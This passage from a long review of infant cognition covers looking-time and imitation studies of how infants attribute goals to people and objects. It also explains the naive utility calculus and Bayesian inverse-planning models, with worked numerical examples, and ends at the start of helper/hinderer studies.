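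If the mittens only made the purpose of a reach clear, a clearer display should work just as well. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, tested this with 152 three-month-olds who had no training. In some films the person picked the ball up. In others she touched it and it lit up with a soft sound. In a third version her fingers stopped two centimetres from the ball, which lit up half a second later.

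| What happened to the ball | Barrier during habituation | Infants | Looking at arched reach | Looking at direct reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gloved hand lifted it | In the way | 20 | 18.0 seconds | 16.8 seconds |
| A bare hand lifted it | In the way | 20 | 9.7 seconds | 8.0 seconds |
| It lit up when touched | In the way | 20 | 15.4 seconds | 12.4 seconds |
| It lit up when touched | Behind the ball | 20 | 8.8 seconds | 10.1 seconds |
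| It lit up untouched, after a delay | In the way | 20 | 15.3 seconds | 16.4 seconds |
| Repeat: it lit up when touched | In the way | 26 | 12.2 seconds | 7.8 seconds |
| Repeat: it lit up untouched, after a delay | In the way | 26 | 11.4 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

When the hand only lifted the ball, the results were weak. The difference for the bare hand just reached significance and was not reliably larger than the difference for the glove. When a touch made the ball light up, infants clearly looked longer at the needless arch if the barrier had been in the way earlier. The preference disappeared when the ball lit up without contact. The last two rows come from a preregistered replication in which the researchers did not know which film an infant was seeing, and it gave the same result as the first round. The replication makes this the best evidence so far that infants respond to efficiency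 before they can reach. The finding also fits Liu and Almeida's pooled analysis, in which a visible effect on contact mattered more than mitten training.

Liu and her colleagues mention a simpler explanation, which an anonymous reviewer suggested. The infants may have no expectation about efficiency and may just notice that an obstacle is missing from a familiar path. Its absence would be less striking on a new, direct path. This could explain much of the barrier research, including the 1995 experiment, where a rectangle also disappeared for the control group, but the circle had not been jumping over it. It doesn't easily explain why the preference depends on contact, because the barrier vanished in the same way when the hand stopped short of the ball. Infants would have to care about missing obstacles only when the action appears to cause something, which is already fairly close to seeing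 obstacles as constraints on an action. It is also harder to explain Liu and Spelke's six-month-olds this way, because their test events still included a barrier in the ball's path.

### Switching on a lamp with the forehead

All of this evidence comes from looking times. A well-known imitation study seemed to show that infants also use the same principle to decide what to do themselves. It followed a 1988 experiment in which Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who leaned forward and switched on a light box by touching it with her forehead. A week later, two thirds of the infants did the same, while none of the infants who had not seen her did. This is odd if infants care about efficiency, because pressing the box with a hand is much easier.

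Gergely, Bekkering and Király proposed in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* that the infants had noticed the woman could have used her free hands, and had inferred that using her head must have some advantage. To test this, the researchers added a condition in which she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. This gave her an obvious reason to use her head that didn't apply to the infants. In the results published in 2002, 69% of the infants who had seen her with free hands (9 of 13) copied the forehead touch, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket (3 of 14).

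The evidence for this effect comes from only 27 infants. All of them pressed the box with a hand, including those who also used their heads, so the imitators had not simply concluded that the forehead was the better method.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, proposed instead that the strange sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket distracts infants from what she does with her head. They changed how eye-catching the surroundings were in both conditions and found the opposite of what the rational account predicts. When infants had five minutes to get used to the blanket first, about 70% copied the forehead touch even though her hands were occupied, according to SciTechDaily. Moritz Daum, one of the researchers, argued that if infants were reasoning about her hands, a longer look at the blanket should, if anything, have made them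 copy her less.

Markus Paulus and three colleagues, including Harold Bekkering from the original team, had proposed a motor explanation in 2011. They suggested that infants copy an action more readily when they can match it to their own movements. To touch a box with its head, a 14-month-old has to lean forward with its hands on the table for support. The woman with free hands also had hers on the table, but the woman in the blanket leaned forward without support, which infants of that age can't easily do. The infants' sense of balance would then explain the difference in copying.

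Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Researchers in Leipzig had found the same pattern in 12-month-olds with a task that involved no blanket and no leaning. An adult made a toy animal take an unusual route to its destination, and the infants copied that route less often when a barrier had left no other choice. Gergely's group later gave communication a larger role. In its experiments, 14-month-olds copied an odd new action only if the adult had addressed them while demonstrating it, and only if they could see it as a means to some end. The group argued that infants take being addressed as a sign that an action is worth learning, even when it looks inefficient. Being addressed also gets their attention, so its effect is compatible with Beisert's explanation, but it is harder to explain by distraction why infants copied only actions they could see as a means to an end.

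## Which moving things infants treat as agents

Infants expected an animated circle to take the short way to its goal. But in Woodward's experiments, after a rod or a mechanical claw repeatedly touched the same toy, they did not seem to expect it to return to that toy. Perhaps infants understand the goals of people first and only later extend the idea to other things. Or perhaps they are ready to attribute a goal to anything that behaves like an agent, and the rod and the claw did not behave enough like one.

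Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon (2005) repeated Woodward's experiment in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, replacing the hand with a box that moved by itself. Five-month-olds looked longer when the box switched to the other object than when it followed the first one to its new position. At the time, five months was also the youngest age at which anyone had found that infants attribute goals to people. If infants learned about goals from people first, they should understand a hand before a box, but there was no sign of such a gap.

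In 2011, Luo reported the same result in three-month-olds. This is hard to reconcile with the mitten studies, in which untrained three-month-olds looked equally long at both of a hand's reaches. Woo and colleagues blamed the ambiguous display, but it is not obvious why a box's goal should be clearer than a hand's.

Biro and colleagues call the two positions "human first" and "agent first". On the human-first view, infants have to recognise something as human before they attribute a goal to it. Andrew Meltzoff thought that newborns relate other people's movements to their own, whereas Woodward thought that infants learn gradually, through their own actions, which human movements have goals. On the agent-first view, people are one kind of agent among others. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) defend a version in which infants first identify a new thing as an agent and then work out its goals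 and what information it has. Biro and colleagues prefer a third position, that if a thing's movement is an efficient way to reach some outcome, infants can treat that outcome as its goal without classifying the thing at all.

### Moving without a push

David Premack proposed in 1990 that people automatically see a movement as intentional if it starts by itself. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a 2023 review, cites evidence that babies a few days old prefer to look at simple shapes that move by themselves. By five months, infants also draw conclusions from such movement. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* describes an experiment by Luo and others in which infants who had seen a box move by itself were not surprised when it reversed direction or stayed still after something hit it. Infants were surprised by these events if they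 had seen only a hand move the box.

An infant could conclude from this that the box has its own source of power, like a wind-up toy, without thinking that it has a goal. Infants also don't seem to think a self-moving box is an animal. According to *There's something inside*, they are not surprised when such a box turns out to be hollow, unless it has features such as fur or they have seen a person interact with it socially.

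Infants do not always attribute goals to objects that move by themselves. In 2005, Kamewari and colleagues ran the barrier test on six-and-a-half-month-olds with a real person, a humanoid robot and a moving box. The infants attributed a goal to the person and the robot, but not to the box. Younger infants did attribute a goal to Luo and Baillargeon's box, perhaps because it could approach either of two objects.

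An object also does not have to move by itself for infants to treat it as an agent. Twelve-month-olds expected a ball to take an efficient path even after they saw another ball knock it into motion. In *Twelve-month-old infants rationally attribute goals to inanimate objects*, 48 infants saw a circle travel to a toy, either by itself or after a rod launched it. They responded as if the circle had a goal in both cases.

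Biro and colleagues found that self-propulsion might still matter when a movement is otherwise ambiguous. They showed 83 twelve-month-olds an animation in which one circle touched a small circle, which then rolled straight across the screen to a large one. For half the infants, the small circle moved at once, as if pushed. For the rest, it paused for half a second first, which made it look self-propelled. The infants then saw the small circle jump over an obstacle, bump into the obstacle or hop over nothing. Those who had seen the pause looked longest at the pointless hop, while the others looked about equally at all three events.

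But the infants who had seen the pause also accepted the bump as readily as the jump, although a circle that stops at an obstacle never reaches its supposed goal. The researchers suggested that the circle's goal could equally have been to get away from the other circle, which had touched it, but admitted that they thought of this only after seeing the results. Infants also looked reliably longer at the hop in only two of the six orders in which they saw the events.

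### Different routes to the same end

An agent usually varies its movements to reach the same goal. Gergely Csibra repeated the failed box test with a box that went around the obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and six-month-olds attributed a goal to it.

In the detour experiment mentioned earlier, Hernik and Southgate (2012, *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*) showed infants a plain red block approaching a single object. For 16 infants, the block had to go around a wall, taking a longer detour when the wall was wider. When a second object appeared, these infants looked for 10.8 seconds if the block went to the new object and 7.4 seconds if it went to the old one. Another 16 infants saw the block follow a similarly curved path with no wall in the way, and looked for 5.1 and 6.0 seconds, respectively. In a later control, the wall was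 too short to justify the detour, and again infants did not look longer when the block went to the new object.

In 2007, Szilvia Biro and Alan Leslie tested whether infants between 6 and 12 months old would attribute a goal to a wooden rod, the kind of object to which infants in Woodward's study had not attributed one. The older infants did so if the rod moved by itself and had an obvious effect on the toy it reached. The youngest also needed to see it reach the toy in varied ways. Luo and Baillargeon had found that even younger infants needed less evidence to attribute a goal to a box. The difference may be that a rod looks more like a tool that somebody out of sight is holding.

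Self-propulsion and varied approach can also identify different objects as agents. Biro and colleagues give the example of one disc chasing another. The fleeing disc turns and speeds up unpredictably, so it looks self-propelled. The chaser moves at a constant speed but keeps adjusting its course to follow the other disc, so it looks as if it has a goal. An infant who used only one of these cues would treat only one disc as an agent.

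### Faces and replies

Infants may also recognise an agent by its face or by the way it responds to them. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, showed 12-month-olds a brown, furry object about the size of a dog. It had either a simple face or none. For some infants, it beeped when they made a sound and flashed a light when they moved. For others, it beeped and flashed just as much, but on a schedule taken from another infant's session, so its behaviour was mostly unrelated to their own. After a minute, the object beeped, turned 45 degrees towards one of two lamps and stayed there. The researchers counted infants' looks to that side and subtracted their looks to the other.

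| What the infants faced | Did it respond to them? | Infants | Average difference in looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Yes | 15 | 1.62 |
| Object with a face | Yes | 13 | 1.54 |
| Object without a face | Yes | 20 | 1.35 |
| Object with a face | No | 13 | 1.18 |
| Object without a face | No | 19 | −0.46 |

Infants followed an object's turn if it had a face or behaved responsively, and having both made little difference. They followed the responsive object with a face about as much as they followed a person. They did not reliably follow the object that had neither, though it also turned by itself. However, infants might follow an object's turn without attributing a goal to the object.

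In 2004, Shimizu and Johnson used a faceless, oval object in a version of Woodward's experiment. Infants attributed a goal to it only if it moved by itself, had responded to its surroundings, and rotated before it set off, as if turning away from one toy to choose the other. If an unfamiliar object has no face, responding may be enough to make infants follow where it turns, but there is no good evidence that it is enough for them to attribute a goal to it.

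Infants can treat an object as an agent after watching it interact with someone else, but the kind of interaction matters. In *Contingency Is Not Enough*, Beier and Carey (2013) let infants of 12 and 13 months watch an experimenter with a beeping, furry object. He talked to it in one condition, clapped at it as in a baby's clapping game in another, and looked at the floor in silence while it beeped in a third. Further experiments changed his behaviour but kept the object's replies equally well timed. Infants followed the object's turns in only some of these conditions, and the pattern suggested that they needed to see the exchange as social. When infants interact with an object directly, they seem to follow it even after much odder exchanges. In one study, 12-month-olds followed an animated figure that had moved in response to their leg kicks.

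*Agency Attribution in Infancy* describes how six-month-olds watched a claw either help a character open a box or prevent the character from opening it. The infants later treated the claw as an agent only if it had hindered the character.

### Could it just be attention?

Attention and memory could explain many of these results without assuming that infants have a concept of an agent. An object that turns might draw an infant's gaze in the same direction, as an arrow does. An object that approaches a toy might make the toy more memorable, so the infant would notice when something else happened to it.

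The furry object that infants did not follow is good evidence against the first version. It had the same shape as the others, gave the same beep and made the same turn, and infants looked away from it about as often, but in no particular direction. The lamps also stayed off during the test, so infants got no reward for looking the right way. In Beier and Carey's version of the experiment, both lamps came on at once, which rewarded a look to either side equally.

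Johnson and colleagues concede that their data also fit another explanation, that infants might follow anything they categorize as responsive without crediting it with a mind. This category would also have to include unresponsive objects with faces. A separate group of adults described the object in mental terms, such as saying that it was looking around, in exactly the conditions where infants had followed it. This gives some support to the view that infants credit the object with a mind, but it only shows how adults interpret the display, and infants could respond to the same cues for simpler reasons.

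The most useful control for approaches to a toy is the version with only one toy. A box that repeatedly approaches the only toy on the stage should draw at least as much attention to it as when there are two, yet infants then show no preference at test. Hernik and Southgate also measured how long infants looked at each object when the second one first appeared. Infants who had seen the necessary detour did not look longer at the new object than those who had seen the needless one. Attention to the objects is therefore a poor explanation for the difference that appeared once the block moved.

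### Robots and virtual animals

Infants treated Kamewari's robot as an agent but not a box, although both moved by themselves. The robot's human shape may have made the difference, but comparing one robot with one box can't show which of the robot's features mattered. Two studies from 2026 tried to find out what other animals rely on to recognise agents. In *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs*, Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai (2026) tested dogs with a robot and concluded that dogs expect a thing to pursue goals if its movement makes it seem alive.

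Chimpanzees seemed to rely more on appearance. In *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* (Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues, 2026), six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo played a touchscreen game in which they chased a virtual pig or boar to earn fruit. In half the trials they lost the prey to a competitor, either a monkey, a cube or a pyramid. Some competitors moved to the prey and others stood beside it. The researchers recorded whether the chimpanzees vocalised, gestured or made faces at the competitor. The chimpanzees reacted this way much more often to monkeys than to shapes, and whether the competitor moved had no significant effect.

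The comparison is imperfect because the monkeys' heads bobbed even when they stood still, whereas the stationary shapes didn't move at all. The moving competitors also took a fixed, straight path. An infant would have little reason to attribute a goal to a cube that moved only in this way, so the experiment doesn't show that chimpanzees would ignore a cube that responded to them or went around obstacles.

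### Finishing what someone failed to do

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested whether 18-month-olds can infer a goal from failed attempts to reach it. An adult showed the children five unfamiliar objects, including a small dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard enough. Ten children saw him succeed with each object. Ten others saw him try three times and fail, for instance because his hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell. When given the objects, children who had seen only failures carried out the intended act with an average of 4.0 of the five, compared with 3.8 for those who had seen it done. The average was 1.2 for children who had seen no demonstration and 1.0 for those who had seen the adult handle the objects in other ways.

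Children of this age readily copy odd movements. Nine of the ten in the last group copied at least one of the adult's pointless movements, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. Yet the children who saw failed attempts usually did what the adult had tried and failed to do straight away.

Meltzoff then built a device with pincers that pulled at the dumbbell and slipped off in the same way as a hand. Of 30 children who watched a person fail, 18 pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 3 of the 30 who watched the device. Both groups watched closely and showed no sign of fear. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds understand people, but not inanimate objects, in terms of goals and intentions.

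The second half of that conclusion is too broad. The device had no face and could not respond to the children. In 2001, Johnson, Booth and O'Hearn found that 15-month-olds did complete the failed acts of a non-human agent that had a face, moved by itself and responded to others. The cues that made infants follow a furry object's turns also seem to affect whether they complete an agent's failed acts.

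Attributing an intention also takes more than attributing a goal, because the child has to credit the person with a plan in which pulling is the chosen means of getting the dumbbell apart. Children's responses to the failed attempt show that they can work out an outcome they have not seen, but 12-month-olds did something similar when they expected one circle to catch another after the film had stopped. Csibra and Gergely would say that neither inference requires thinking about the agent's mind. Meltzoff left open whether 18-month-olds see mental states as the causes of what people do.

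Carpenter's group in Leipzig notes that other researchers have replicated Meltzoff's result with 18-month-olds but did not find it at 12 months. Younger infants may still have some idea of a goal, because finishing someone else's action requires a child to infer the missing result and then produce it by hand. Even at 18 months, about half the children could not fit one of Meltzoff's objects, a plastic square, over its peg.

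## Inferring how much an agent wants something from what it pays

Two agents can pursue the same goal but want it to very different degrees. Adults often judge how much someone wants something by what they are willing to do to get it. If a man climbs a steep hill to visit one friend but won't climb a gentler one to visit another, he probably prefers the first friend. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether infants make the same inference.

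### Barriers, ramps and gaps

In the first experiment, 24 ten-month-olds watched an animated character respond to two target characters. In each event, one target jumped and made a noise, the character set off towards it, and a barrier fell in the way. Sometimes the character looked up at the barrier, made a pleased "Mmmm!", backed up and jumped over. Other times it made a neutral "Hmmm" and returned to where it had started. For one target, the character jumped a low barrier and refused a medium one. For the other, it jumped the medium barrier and refused a high one. The character jumped and refused equally often for each target, and made the same sounds for both.

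In the test, the character stood on level ground halfway between the targets and went to one of them. Infants looked longer when it chose the target for which it had jumped only the low barrier, as if they had expected it to choose the other.

A jump over a higher barrier is also longer and faster, so infants might have responded to distance or speed instead of effort. The second experiment therefore used ramps of three slopes and controlled for distance and speed. The third used gaps in the ground. Jumps across wider gaps were longer and faster, but every jump rose to the same height and took the same time.

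| Obstacle | Infants | Looking when it chose the target it had done less for | Looking when it chose the target it had done more for | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds | 0.50 |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds | 0.41 |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds | 0.40 |

Height could explain the results for barriers and ramps but not gaps, and path length could explain those for barriers and gaps but not ramps. Liu and colleagues concluded that infants had used something more abstract, such as effort or physical work. They could not tell whether infants think in terms of the exertion an agent feels or the force needed to move it.

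Before the third experiment, infants saw a ball roll off the edge of each gap and shatter, so they may have thought that wider gaps were more dangerous, not just harder to cross. A follow-up, *Dangerous Ground*, tested danger directly and concluded that one-year-olds are sensitive to it when they watch others act.

The evidence is fairly strong for a looking-time study. Chance alone would produce differences this large, in either direction, about 2% of the time for barriers, 3% for ramps and 4% for gaps. The researchers predicted the direction of the second and third results but not the first, and they preregistered the third experiment. When they pooled all 80 infants, the average looking times were 27.0 and 21.6 seconds, and chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 times.

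### Reward minus cost

The experiments tested a proposal by Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*. They suggested that people assume, from early infancy, that agents choose whatever gives them the highest utility, where

utility = reward − cost.

The reward is how much the agent values the outcome, and the cost is what it gives up to get it. An agent should act only if the reward is greater than the cost. The theory is called "naïve" because it describes how ordinary people think others make decisions, rather than how people actually make them. Real choices often violate it, especially in economic experiments, but it may still predict simple actions well enough, such as whether someone will cross a room for a biscuit.

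Under the teleological stance, an observer takes an agent's goal as given and judges whether the agent pursues it efficiently. With the utility calculus, the observer can also explain why the agent chooses one goal over another or gives up. An agent that makes a great effort must expect a high reward, whereas one that makes little effort might expect a small reward or a large one. If an agent refuses something that takes little effort, it hardly wants it, but a refusal reveals little when the effort required is great. In the barrier experiment, the medium barrier is therefore the most informative, because the character jumped it for one target and not for the other.

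Five-year-olds can make such inferences. In one experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues review, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but chose cookies when the cookies were closer. Children said the puppet preferred crackers, even though it had chosen each once. In another experiment, two puppets took cookies from a low box instead of crackers from a high one. Children knew that one puppet liked crackers more and the other liked both equally. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, they picked the one that liked crackers more, since the other had no reason to climb for crackers when it could easily reach the cookies.

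Jara-Ettinger and colleagues had less evidence about infants when they made the proposal. They cited the study in which infants copied a woman who switched on a lamp with her forehead, but as described earlier, distraction or balance might explain that result. They also said that experiments still needed to compare a path's length, straightness, duration and energy use to find out whether infants have one general measure of cost. The experiments with barriers, ramps and gaps began to make those comparisons.

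### Working backwards from an action

Researchers turn this idea into exact predictions using inverse planning, a method described in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009). Planning means working out what to do to reach a goal, and inverse planning reverses this by inferring the goal from what an agent does. It calculates how likely the observed actions would be if the agent had each possible goal.

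The observer starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each goal before the agent moves. If the agent could be heading for any of three objects and the observer knows nothing else, each goal might have a prior probability of one third.

Next, the observer needs a rule for how agents choose. Baker and colleagues assume that an agent usually takes the best action but sometimes makes mistakes, and that worse actions are less likely. Formally, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its utility multiplied by a number called β (beta):

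P(action | goal) = exp(β × utility of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × utility) over all available actions.

The vertical bar means "given". If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it takes the best action. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, a straight step cost 1 and a diagonal step cost the square root of 2. Standing still also cost 1, which gave the agent a reason to keep moving, and the costs stopped once it reached its goal. The utility of a step was the negative of the total cost the agent could expect to incur if it took that step.

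The observer then combines the prior with the choice rule by using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(actions).

The result is the posterior, the probability of each goal after the observer has seen the actions. The last term is the same for every goal and makes the posteriors add up to 1. To predict what the agent will do next, the observer works out the probability of an action under each goal, multiplies it by that goal's posterior and adds the results.

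Baker and colleagues compared the model with the judgements of 16 adults, who watched a circle move through mazes and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked goals. When the circle went around a solid wall, the adults at first rated two of the goals about equally likely. When the wall had a gap that offered a shorter way to one of those two goals, they rated that goal less likely after the same detour. They were considering the path the circle could have taken as well as the one it took. The best-fitting version of the model allowed the agent to change goals along the way.

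### An example with two barriers

Suppose an agent can approach a red target or a blue one. Jumping a low barrier lowers its utility by 1, jumping a high barrier lowers it by 3, and staying put has a utility of 0. An observer thinks it equally likely that the agent values red at 4 and blue at 2, or the reverse. The observer then sees the agent jump the low barrier for blue, jump the high barrier for red and refuse to jump the high barrier for blue.

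If the agent prefers red, the first jump has a utility of 2 − 1 = 1. With β set to 1, the probability of that jump is exp(1) ÷ (exp(1) + exp(0)), or 0.73. If the agent prefers blue, the utility is 4 − 1 = 3 and the probability is 0.95. The first jump is therefore weak evidence that the agent prefers blue, but the other two events are stronger evidence that it prefers red. The table gives the probabilities for two values of β.

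| What the observer sees | Prefers red, β = 1 | Prefers blue, β = 1 | Prefers red, β = 3 | Prefers blue, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps low barrier for blue | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Jumps high barrier for red | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Refuses high barrier for blue | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| All three (the product) | 0.391 | 0.069 | 0.864 | 0.002 |
| Posterior | 85% | 15% | 99.7% | 0.3% |

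The two priors are equal, so they cancel, and the posterior for red when β is 1 is 0.391 ÷ (0.391 + 0.069), or 85%.

Now the barriers disappear, and the agent chooses between two targets that are equally easy to reach. With β at 1, an agent that prefers red will choose red with probability 0.88, and one that prefers blue will choose red with probability 0.12. Weighting these by the posteriors gives the observer's prediction that the agent will choose red, 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12, or about 77%. The observer should be somewhat surprised if the agent goes to blue. With β at 3, the observer expects red with 99% probability and should be much more surprised by blue. With β at 0.1, the agent's choices are so erratic that the observer learns almost nothing from them, so the posterior for red is only 53% and the prediction is close to an even split.

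A high β makes the observer more confident, but it also makes unexpected behaviour harder to explain. Suppose the agent had jumped the high barrier for blue as well. With β at 3, the three jumps together would have a probability of less than 5% whichever target the agent preferred. With β at 1, the figures would be 14% and 19%. If the observer also considered a third possibility, that the agent values both targets at 4, the jumps would have a probability of 91% under that possibility with β at 3. The model's conclusions therefore depend heavily on which goals the observer considers.

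### When the agent is wrong about the world

So far, the agent has known what is behind each barrier. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended inverse planning to agents that may be ignorant or mistaken. In one example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck parked nearby. A building hides the only other parking space. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds a Lebanese truck there, then turns back and buys Korean food. Adults who watched an animation of this concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was probably behind the building, even though no Mexican truck ever appeared.

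The extended model first computes what the agent can see from where it stands. The agent updates its beliefs accordingly, then chooses among actions by their expected utility given those beliefs, using the same β rule as before. The observer runs this process for many combinations of desires and starting beliefs and compares how likely each one makes the observed walk. This gives a joint posterior over beliefs and desires. The student's detour alone doesn't show that he wants Mexican food, because he might want Lebanese food and expect to find it. His turning back makes it more likely that he wants Mexican food.

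A simplified calculation shows why belief matters. Suppose the student values Mexican food at 8, Korean at 4 and Lebanese at 2. Walking to the Korean truck subtracts 1 from his utility, and walking around the building subtracts 3. If he knows that the Lebanese truck is behind the building, going there has a utility of −1, compared with 3 for the Korean truck. If β is 1 and we ignore the option of turning back, he would go around the building about 2% of the time. If he is sure that the Mexican truck is there, the utility of going rises to 5 and the probability to about 88%. False-belief tasks also depend on the difference between what is there and what the agent believes is there.

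Baker and colleagues tested the extended model against 16 adults' ratings of the agent's desires and beliefs in 73 scenes. They also tested simpler models. One assumed that the agent always knew the truth, and another that walking took no effort. A third ignored mental states and predicted the ratings directly from how the agent had moved towards each place. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's predictions rose and fell exactly in line with people's ratings.

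| Model | Correlation with desire ratings | Correlation with belief ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

On beliefs, the movement cues did about as well as the full model, but their predictions mostly fell into two clusters, so they separated high ratings from low ones without capturing much of the variation in between. They also did worse in a second experiment, in which 176 adults looked at still pictures of the path an agent had taken in search of food and inferred where three hidden food carts were. The full model's correlation was 0.91 and the movement cues' was 0.61, even though the researchers had fitted new weights to the cues. The researchers excluded five scenes from their analysis of the first experiment because a rational agent would not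 have behaved as the agent did in them, so the good fit applies only to behaviour that makes sense as a plan.

In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) extended the method to social goals as well, using it to infer whether one agent is trying to help or hinder another.

### Choices that infants did not seem to expect

If ten-month-olds have a general utility calculus, they should be able to apply it to other choices. Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues tested two such choices in *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?* (2020). The team included Gergely Csibra, one of the psychologists who proposed the teleological stance.

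In the first experiment, 24 infants watched an agent repeatedly choose, for instance, a banana over a strawberry. In the test, the agent went to either one banana or a group of three. If infants expect agents to prefer more of a good thing, they should have looked longer when it went to the single banana. Instead, they looked longer when it went to the three, for 19.3 seconds compared with 15.0. The Bayes factor was 73 in favour of an effect, but an ordinary significance test was less conclusive, since chance would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time. Neither analysis supports the prediction that infants expect agents to prefer more.

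Schlingloff and colleagues suggest that three bananas may have looked new, or that infants may not assume an agent will value a larger amount more. Infants might also have learned only that the agent approaches a banana, without thinking of the agent as choosing between options.

The second experiment tested the role of effort more directly. The agent jumped over a high wall for a banana on some occasions and a low wall on others. In the test, it could jump either wall to get an identical banana. With β at 1 and the effort values from the worked example, inverse planning predicts that it will choose the low wall 88% of the time. Another 24 infants looked for 29.9 seconds when it chose the high wall and 27.1 when it chose the low one. Only 14 of them looked longer at the high-wall choice, and the difference was not significant, although a Bayes factor of 5.4 gave it some support. The difference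 was much clearer in an unplanned analysis of only each infant's first look. The researchers repeated the experiment with another 24 infants and no sound effects, in case the sounds had kept drawing infants back to the screen. Taking both versions together, they concluded that ten-month-olds did not expect the agent to choose the banana that took less effort to reach.

Older infants have done better on similar tasks. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked for 10.3 seconds when an agent took the harder of two ways to the same goal and 8.1 seconds when it took the easier one. Schlingloff and colleagues also mention a 2013 study in which 16-month-olds expected a person to take whichever of two identical objects needed fewer steps to reach. The ability to compare options may develop after ten months, but these studies used different displays, so the difference may not be due to age.

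### Does a good fit mean that infants calculate?

Liu and colleagues argue that infants do something like inverse planning. Their computational model accounted for all the results of their own three experiments and of several earlier studies of how infants understand actions. Simpler models that used only costs, only rewards or particular visual cues each failed to account for some of these results.

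One general ability arguably explains the results better than a separate rule for every experiment. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) draws a similar contrast between recognising social situations from cues and having a model of how agents choose. With such a model, an infant can predict what an agent will do in situations the infant has never seen. In the barrier, ramp and gap experiments, infants had never seen the character choose between the two targets, yet they seemed to expect a particular choice.

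But a looking-time experiment of this kind usually shows only which of two events infants look at longer. In the worked example, every value of β above zero predicts that the agent will choose red. The infant results can't distinguish an observer who is 77% sure from one who is 99% sure, or from one who follows a simple rule such as "agents prefer whatever they have worked harder for". That rule predicts all three of the 2017 results. Like the utility account, it links effort to preference, but it requires no probabilities and no subtraction of effort from reward. Liu and colleagues claim only that infants rank rewards, not that they assign numbers to them.

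Adults provide much more detailed data than infants, with graded ratings for dozens of scenes. Even so, Baker and colleagues call their account of adults a computational-level theory. This is the vision scientist David Marr's term for a theory that describes what problem the mind solves and what answers it reaches, but not the steps it takes. People might guess an agent's desires first, then its beliefs, and revise each in turn, or they might use learned shortcuts that give nearly the same answers. Baker and colleagues also note that they tested only adults and don't intend their model to describe what infants are born with.

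The results in *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* are similarly ambiguous. The paper notes that toddlers might judge helpers only by how hard the task is, or might infer from a person's effort how much that person wants to succeed.

Inverse planning produces probabilities, but researchers measure how many seconds infants look. To connect the two, they need a theory of why infants keep looking. *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults* offers one, in which people look for as long as they expect to learn something. The journal eLife's assessment called this an advance on vaguer models that researchers can fit to any pattern after seeing the data. The same concern applies to utility models of infants. Infants' failure to expect an agent to choose three bananas over one need not count against such a model if its supporters can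 decide afterwards that infants don't see three bananas as a greater reward.

Better evidence would come from displays in which the model and the simpler rules predict different choices. Suppose an agent jumps a high barrier for blue when nothing else is available. Later, it ignores a blue target that it could reach without jumping and jumps a low barrier to reach red. The agent has worked harder for blue, so the effort rule predicts that it will choose blue again. With the numbers from the worked example and β at 1, inverse planning gives an 85% probability that the agent prefers red. An infant who remembered only the last choice would also expect red, so the experiment would need further versions in which the agent's last choice differs from the model's prediction.

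## Do infants prefer those who help?

An observer who can work out what an agent wants can also tell whether another character is helping the agent get it or getting in the way. Psychologists call these characters helpers and hinderers. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007), infants of 6 and 10 months watched a helper and a hinderer and then chose between them.

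The infants sat in front of a stage with a hill on it. A red wooden circle with large plastic eyes moved easily up a gentle slope to a landing, then tried to climb a steeper one. It got a third of the way up, slid back, then got two thirds of the way up on its second try. It slowed down as it climbed and sped up as it slid, as though struggling against gravity. On its third attempt, in half the events, a blue square came from below and bumped the climber to the top, where it bounced up and down. In the other half, a yellow triangle came from above and bumped it down, and it rolled to the bottom. For some infants, the square and the triangle swapped roles. The two events alternated until the infant habituated, and then an experimenter held out both characters. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

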